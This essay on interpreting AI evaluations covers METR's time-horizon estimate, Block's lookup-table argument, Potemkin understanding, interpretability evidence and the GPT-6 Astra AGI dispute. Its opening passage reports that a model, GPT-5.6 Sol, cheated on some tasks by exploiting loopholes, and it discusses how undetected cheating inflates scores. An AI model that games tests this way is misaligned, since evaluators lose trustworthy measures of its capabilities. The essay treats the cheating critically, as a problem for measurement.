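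Leaving out the runs where the model cheated assumes that it would have done as well on those tasks as on similar ones where it did not cheat. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining tasks are the ones it finds easier, and the estimate is too high. Dropping the runs also left METR with no data on several of its informative long tasks, which were already scarce. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

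The interval of 5 to 40 hours reflects uncertainty in the data under METR's chosen scoring rule, but not uncertainty about which rule to use, and the estimates under the other two rules both fall outside it. It also doesn't account for cheating that METR failed to detect, which would count as success under all three rules. METR adds that the prompt and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

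METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the leading models of the time in software and research work. To get a usable time horizon, a tester could close the loopholes, state the rules more clearly and rerun the affected tasks. The new runs would measure how often the model succeeds on those tasks when it cannot use the loopholes.

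## What a pass does and does not show about understanding

If the loopholes in METR's tasks were closed, the results would show how often a model can do the work properly. Many readers also want to know whether the model understands what it is doing, and philosophers disagree about whether behaviour could ever be enough to tell. Some hold that behaviour *underdetermines* the process behind it, meaning that different processes can produce the same behaviour. They add that perhaps only some of these processes involve understanding.

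### Block's table of conversations

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) contains the best-known argument for this view. Block also gives a simpler example, a series of movements that could be throwing or a dance to get ants off, depending on what caused them.

In Block's main argument, programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and keep those in which one party's replies are all sensible. They might keep those replies consistent by answering as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator's next sentence, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

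Block describes a machine that would reply sensibly for an hour whatever the interrogator typed. He says it has the intelligence of a toaster, because its programmers thought of every reply in advance. He compares it to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's games are brilliant, but they are no evidence of his own ability at chess.

Block concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. The process need not be human, and he says it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent because their minds work differently from ours. His argument excludes only certain processes, such as looking up stored conversations. He admits he cannot say exactly what intelligence requires.

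Block says his argument holds even if the table is physically impossible to build. By his rough estimate, there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words. If 10^15 of them make sense and an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, there are (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. But his argument is about a definition. If "intelligent" simply meant "able to converse sensibly", an unintelligent machine with that ability would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor. Since we can describe such a machine without contradiction, he concludes that the definition is wrong.

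AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid this kind of explosion in searching. Someone could amend the definition of intelligence to "able to converse sensibly without such an explosion". Block points out that this concedes his argument, because the new condition is about the internal process.

### Limited storage and new items

The size of the table matters more to a tester than to Block, because the system under test exists and so has limited storage. There are about 8.1 × 10^19 ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers, so a table with a trillion stored sums would cover one pair in 81 million. If a system with room for no more than that correctly adds 100 pairs drawn at random, it is not looking up whole answers. The tester can learn this about the process from only the system's behaviour and a limit on its storage.

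But this excludes only the complete table, and most tests use the sentences and exercises that people tend to write, rather than a random sample of all possible items. Those are the items a system is most likely to have stored. Block himself suggests a hybrid machine with a smaller table and a set of tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which imitated a psychiatrist by turning the user's words into questions. Such a machine might converse as well as many people do when bored or distracted. The shortcuts in the Winograd items and the inference benchmarks are closer to this hybrid than to the complete table, so tests with new items still need control conditions.

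Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, watched a small network move from something like a lookup table to a general method. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs to add in a number system that starts again at zero after 112, as a clock starts again after 12. At first the network got only the training pairs right. Much later in training, it got nearly all the others right too. Its success on the new pairs showed that it had acquired a general method, but the researchers had to look inside the network to find that it treated numbers as angles and added them by combining rotations.

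### Understanding as a pattern of behaviour

Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), rejected the idea that understanding is a hidden event behind a performance. When we call a glass brittle, we mean that it breaks easily, not that something is happening inside it. Similarly, we judge whether a bull's-eye was skill or luck by looking at the marksman's other shots, his explanations and the advice he gives his neighbours. On this view, understanding long division is just being able to solve new problems, spot a slip in someone else's working, explain a step and notice when the method doesn't apply.

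Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour, over a wide range of situations, by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In *Can Machines Think?* (1985), he defended Turing's game as a severe test because an unrestricted conversation can turn to any subject. He thought that nothing in the real world could pass it without being able to do a great many other intelligent things.

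A strong argument for this view is that we credit other people with understanding because of what they say and do, without inspecting their brains. Anyone who denies understanding to a machine with the same broad pattern of behaviour has to say what the machine lacks, and how they know that other people have it. Block's table does not help much here, because it cannot exist. A high score on one benchmark would still not satisfy Ryle or Dennett, because the pattern they describe includes explaining, correcting and applying as well as answering.

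Both sides can accept a functional claim. Block grants that his machine has the capacity to converse sensibly, and denies only that this amounts to intelligence. The claim "This system correctly adds 99% of pairs of ten-digit numbers, however the question is worded" is likewise true or false whichever side is right. For Ryle, a system understands if enough such claims are true of it, whereas Block thinks they could all be true of a system that understands nothing.

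Testers can use both views without settling the dispute. Ryle's view is a reason to test many uses of a concept, and Block's is a reason to look for evidence of the process behind the answers. That evidence is also useful in practice, because the process determines where a system will start to fail.

### Defining a concept and misapplying it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by Marina Mancoridis, Bec Weeks, Keyon Vafa and Sendhil Mullainathan, tests models on several uses of the same concept. The researchers argue that human exams can be short because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, a student who can define a haiku will usually recognise one. If a model misunderstands in ways that people don't, it could answer the exam questions correctly and still fail at other uses of the concept. They call this Potemkin understanding, after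 the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time. They then had to classify examples, produce new ones and edit others. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly said that the word did not rhyme.

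When models had defined a concept correctly, their average "Potemkin rate" was 0.55 for classifying examples and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks. The classification rate is scaled so that random guessing scores 1. Since guessing between two options is wrong half the time, a rate of 0.55 means that the models misclassified about 27% of the examples, not 55%.

The measure is open to other objections. Applying a definition can require unrelated skills. A model that reads text in tokens may know what a haiku is but still miscount the syllables, which would be a failure of performance. The argument also holds only if people who can define a concept can apply it, and teachers know that students often recite definitions they cannot use. Without people's results on the same items, we can't tell how unusual the models' errors are. The models are also old. In a further check, in which models judged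 examples they had produced, the reasoning models contradicted themselves far less often than GPT-4o.

These objections weaken the claim that the models misunderstand concepts in ways humans don't. But for these models, a correct definition was still weak evidence that they could apply the concept. Newer models show a similar gap on ARC puzzles, where they can write a correct program for a rule and then misjudge which grids follow it.

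### Equal scores, different behaviour

A tester can also record how a system goes about a task. Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, gave 30 short psychological tasks to 97 people and to agents based on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 13 of the tasks, the agents' scores were statistically indistinguishable from people's. One of these was a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated visitors. People and agents picked out the right pictures equally well but clicked on them in different orders.

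The researchers then trained a classifier for each task to tell people from agents. On the 13 matched tasks, the classifiers' average AUROC (where 0.5 is no better than chance) was 0.55 when they had only the scores, and 0.88 when they had details such as the order of clicks or how often a player repeated a winning choice.

Agents and people therefore behaved differently even when their scores were equal, though some of the differences may have little to do with thinking. Each agent received a still screenshot and named an action, and separate software performed the click, whereas people moved a mouse. Three of the four researchers also work for Proof of Human, a company with an interest in telling people from machines.

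A system can also learn to imitate the details of human behaviour. In a second experiment, Rmus and colleagues trained models to match people's typical patterns on one of three tasks. A classifier labelled 66% of these models' runs as human, compared with at most 20% for the ordinary agents. It labelled only 20% as human when the models did a task they had not trained on. The training had reproduced the human pattern on one task but had not made the models work in a human way more generally. A detailed record of behaviour rules out more alternative processes than a score does, but Block's argument still applies to it.

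People sometimes infer from a system's human-like results that it works the way people do. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) call this the "ascription fallacy" in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*. They apply this criticism to Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained on more than ten million choices people made in psychology experiments and proposed as a step towards a unified theory of the mind.

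One of Centaur's main tests was a game with two choices per round. The player first picks one of two rockets, each of which flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30%. The player then picks one of two aliens, who may hand over treasure. If an unusual flight leads to treasure, a player who just repeats what worked will take the same rocket again, but one who thinks about the routes will switch, because the other rocket is more likely to reach that planet.

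Da Pelo and colleagues gave five ordinary language models a description of the game's rewards and measured how well the models predicted people's choices. They scored each model by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual choice, so lower is better and guessing scores 0.69. Centaur scored 0.51 and the best of the five scored 0.54, which means Centaur typically gave the person's choice a probability of 60% and the other model gave it 58%. When the researchers removed the information about rewards, the other model's score rose to 0.67, close to guessing.

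This is evidence that a model can predict these choices nearly as well as Centaur without training on millions of human choices. The comparison is rough, though. The researchers estimated the stand-ins' probabilities by asking each question 150 times, at a setting that should make a model give almost the same answer every time. Yet for every decision, the person's choice appeared at least once among the 150 answers, so the answers varied more than expected at that setting.

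The stand-ins also included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Da Pelo and colleagues classify as non-cognitive. That classification is disputed, so a matching score from another language model cannot show that Centaur lacks cognition. It does show that Centaur's score is poor evidence of a specially human-like process. A much simpler program with the same score would have made a stronger case.

### Looking inside a model

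Evidence from inside a model can distinguish processes that produce identical behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line that ended in "grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have produced this same line by improvising until the last word and then looking for a rhyme, or by choosing "rabbit" first and writing a line that led up to it.

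The researchers found patterns of activity for "rabbit" and "habit" at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. That alone does not show that the model used them, so the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", and the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted a pattern for "green", it wrote a different line ending in "green". In a sample of 25 poems, inserting a word at this point produced the intended ending about 70% of the time.

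The intervention makes this strong evidence. If the model looked for a rhyme only when it reached the last word, changing its activity at the start of the line should not have led it to build a different sentence. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the model can choose a word in advance and write towards it, though the researchers found signs of this in only about half the poems they examined.

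Choosing one word a few words ahead also requires much less than planning in Blocksworld, where a system has to compare sequences of actions and track their effects. Even a complete account of the process would not settle whether the model understands its poem, because Block's argument doesn't specify which processes are sufficient for understanding. The finding does let a tester rule out one rival strategy, which would be hard to do from finished poems alone.

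### Crediting a system with too much or too little

In 1894, the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed that nobody should explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough to explain it. Psychologists call this rule *Morgan's canon*. Morgan's fox terrier, Tony, could open the garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him learn this by accident, after weeks of poking his head through the railings to look at the road, but a visitor who had not seen him learn might have thought that Tony understood latches.

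Morgan's canon leads to mistakes when applied too strictly. Reward-based models of transitive inference are in some sense "lower" than learning an order, but they predicted the wrong choices when macaques earned bigger rewards for later items. Morgan later added that the canon allows the higher explanation when there is independent evidence for it. It is also hard to say which explanations of a language model's behaviour count as lower. Thousands of memorised rules are individually simple, but together they may be a more complicated explanation than one general method.

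The opposite mistake is to hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013), the philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word *anthropofabulation* for comparing animals with an exaggerated picture of human ability. Critics make the same mistake with AI when they treat a model's shortcut as proof that it lacks a capability without checking whether people use the same shortcut. For example, people failed half of the altered false-belief stories that were meant to expose weaknesses in language models.

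Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition*, describe two forms of human-centred bias. One is to blame a failure on a lack of competence when something unrelated caused it, as when a harness discards a model's reasoning. The other, which they call *mechanistic chauvinism*, is to dismiss a success because the system did not reach it the way a human would. Nanda's network adds by rotating angles, which people don't do, but it gets the right answer for pairs it has never seen. Denying that it can add in its number system would be mechanistic chauvinism.

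Da Pelo and colleagues give Centaur 0.42 out of 1 for cognitive plausibility. It gets 0.96 for matching people's results in the rocket game but 0.17 for matching their mechanisms. It loses marks, for example, because its memory is not limited to three or four items. That is a fair criticism of Centaur as a theory of the human mind, but it would make no sense to mark it down for this when measuring what it can do, since a better memory doesn't stop it from playing the game.

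A non-human method counts against a claimed capability only if it fails somewhere in the range the claim covers. For example, Claude's digit-sorting rule for a ConceptARC puzzle is objectionable because it gives the wrong colour for some rows, not because a person would have looked at the middle.

### Did GPT-6 Astra's score show general intelligence?

In September 2026, people disputed whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a term with several competing definitions, and both kinds of mistake were possible. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. A footnote says that two harness settings were changed to better match real-world performance, and that the changes do not specifically target the benchmark.

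The launch materials for GPT-6 Astra make no formal claim of AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. But Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at a briefing that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

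Three days later, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

ARC Prize, which ran the test, called the result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but wrote "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its games test a narrow sample of these skills. They have fixed rules and goals and no element of chance, and ARC Prize says they do not represent the complexity of the real world.

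OpenAI's Charter defines AGI differently, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". ARC-AGI-3 does not measure economically valuable work. OpenAI has its own benchmark of professional tasks, GDPval, but EconoTimes (2026) notes that the company reported no GDPval result for Astra. The announcement gives scores on other tests of work, such as 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests the automation of multi-step tasks. Without human scores on the same tasks, that figure can't show whether Astra outperforms humans.

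The likelihood ratio used for the transitive-inference tests also helps to show the problem with Brockman's and Huang's inference. A generally intelligent system would probably score close to 100% on these games, but so would a system that is excellent at learning closed grid games and much weaker at open-ended work. The likelihood ratio between these two possibilities is close to 1, so the score is very weak evidence for one over the other. The same score is decisive evidence against the claim that language models cannot learn unfamiliar games without instructions.

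ARC Prize also reports that Astra described the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of the situation and plan its moves. A model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong, but notes that it relies on while playing are better evidence than an explanation given afterwards. These notes suggest that Astra was working out how the games behaved, as the benchmark intends, rather than trying keys until something happened, but they don't show that it could do the same outside games.

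Forrester accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts. It points out that Marcus helped develop one definition of AGI and then judged Astra by ten requirements from a bet. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada de la AGI* (2026) reports that Marcus estimates Astra might meet one or two of the ten. Forrester's charge deserves consideration, because a critic who chooses the definition after seeing the result can always find one that the system fails. But it doesn't apply to ARC Prize, which said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

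### Wording a report

A report on Astra's results can avoid claiming too much or too little by naming the system and the test conditions, stating the functional claim and the range over which it holds, and presenting any evidence about the underlying process separately from the score. The evidence here does not support the claim that Astra is generally intelligent. Saying that Astra only matches patterns ignores its success on games it had to work out for itself, and the score cannot establish what process Astra used.

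For the test of definitions, a suitable wording would be:

Seven language models tested on 32 concepts defined them correctly about 94% of the time. Even when they had defined a concept correctly, they misclassified about 27% of examples. For these models, a correct definition is weak evidence that they can apply the concept. The results do not show whether people would make fewer errors on the same items, or whether newer models still make these errors.

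And for Astra:

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on 55 games that come without instructions. Astra scored 99.9% in a harness that kept its earlier reasoning between moves, and 62.7% in one that kept only its notes. With its reasoning kept, it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In that harness, Astra can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar grid games of this kind, usually in fewer moves than a typical person. Its notes suggest that it did so by forming general rules, but the test did not examine its internal activity. Because the games have fixed rules and goals, the scores do not show how well Astra would handle open-ended work. They also do not show whether it understands the games in any sense beyond being able to play them.
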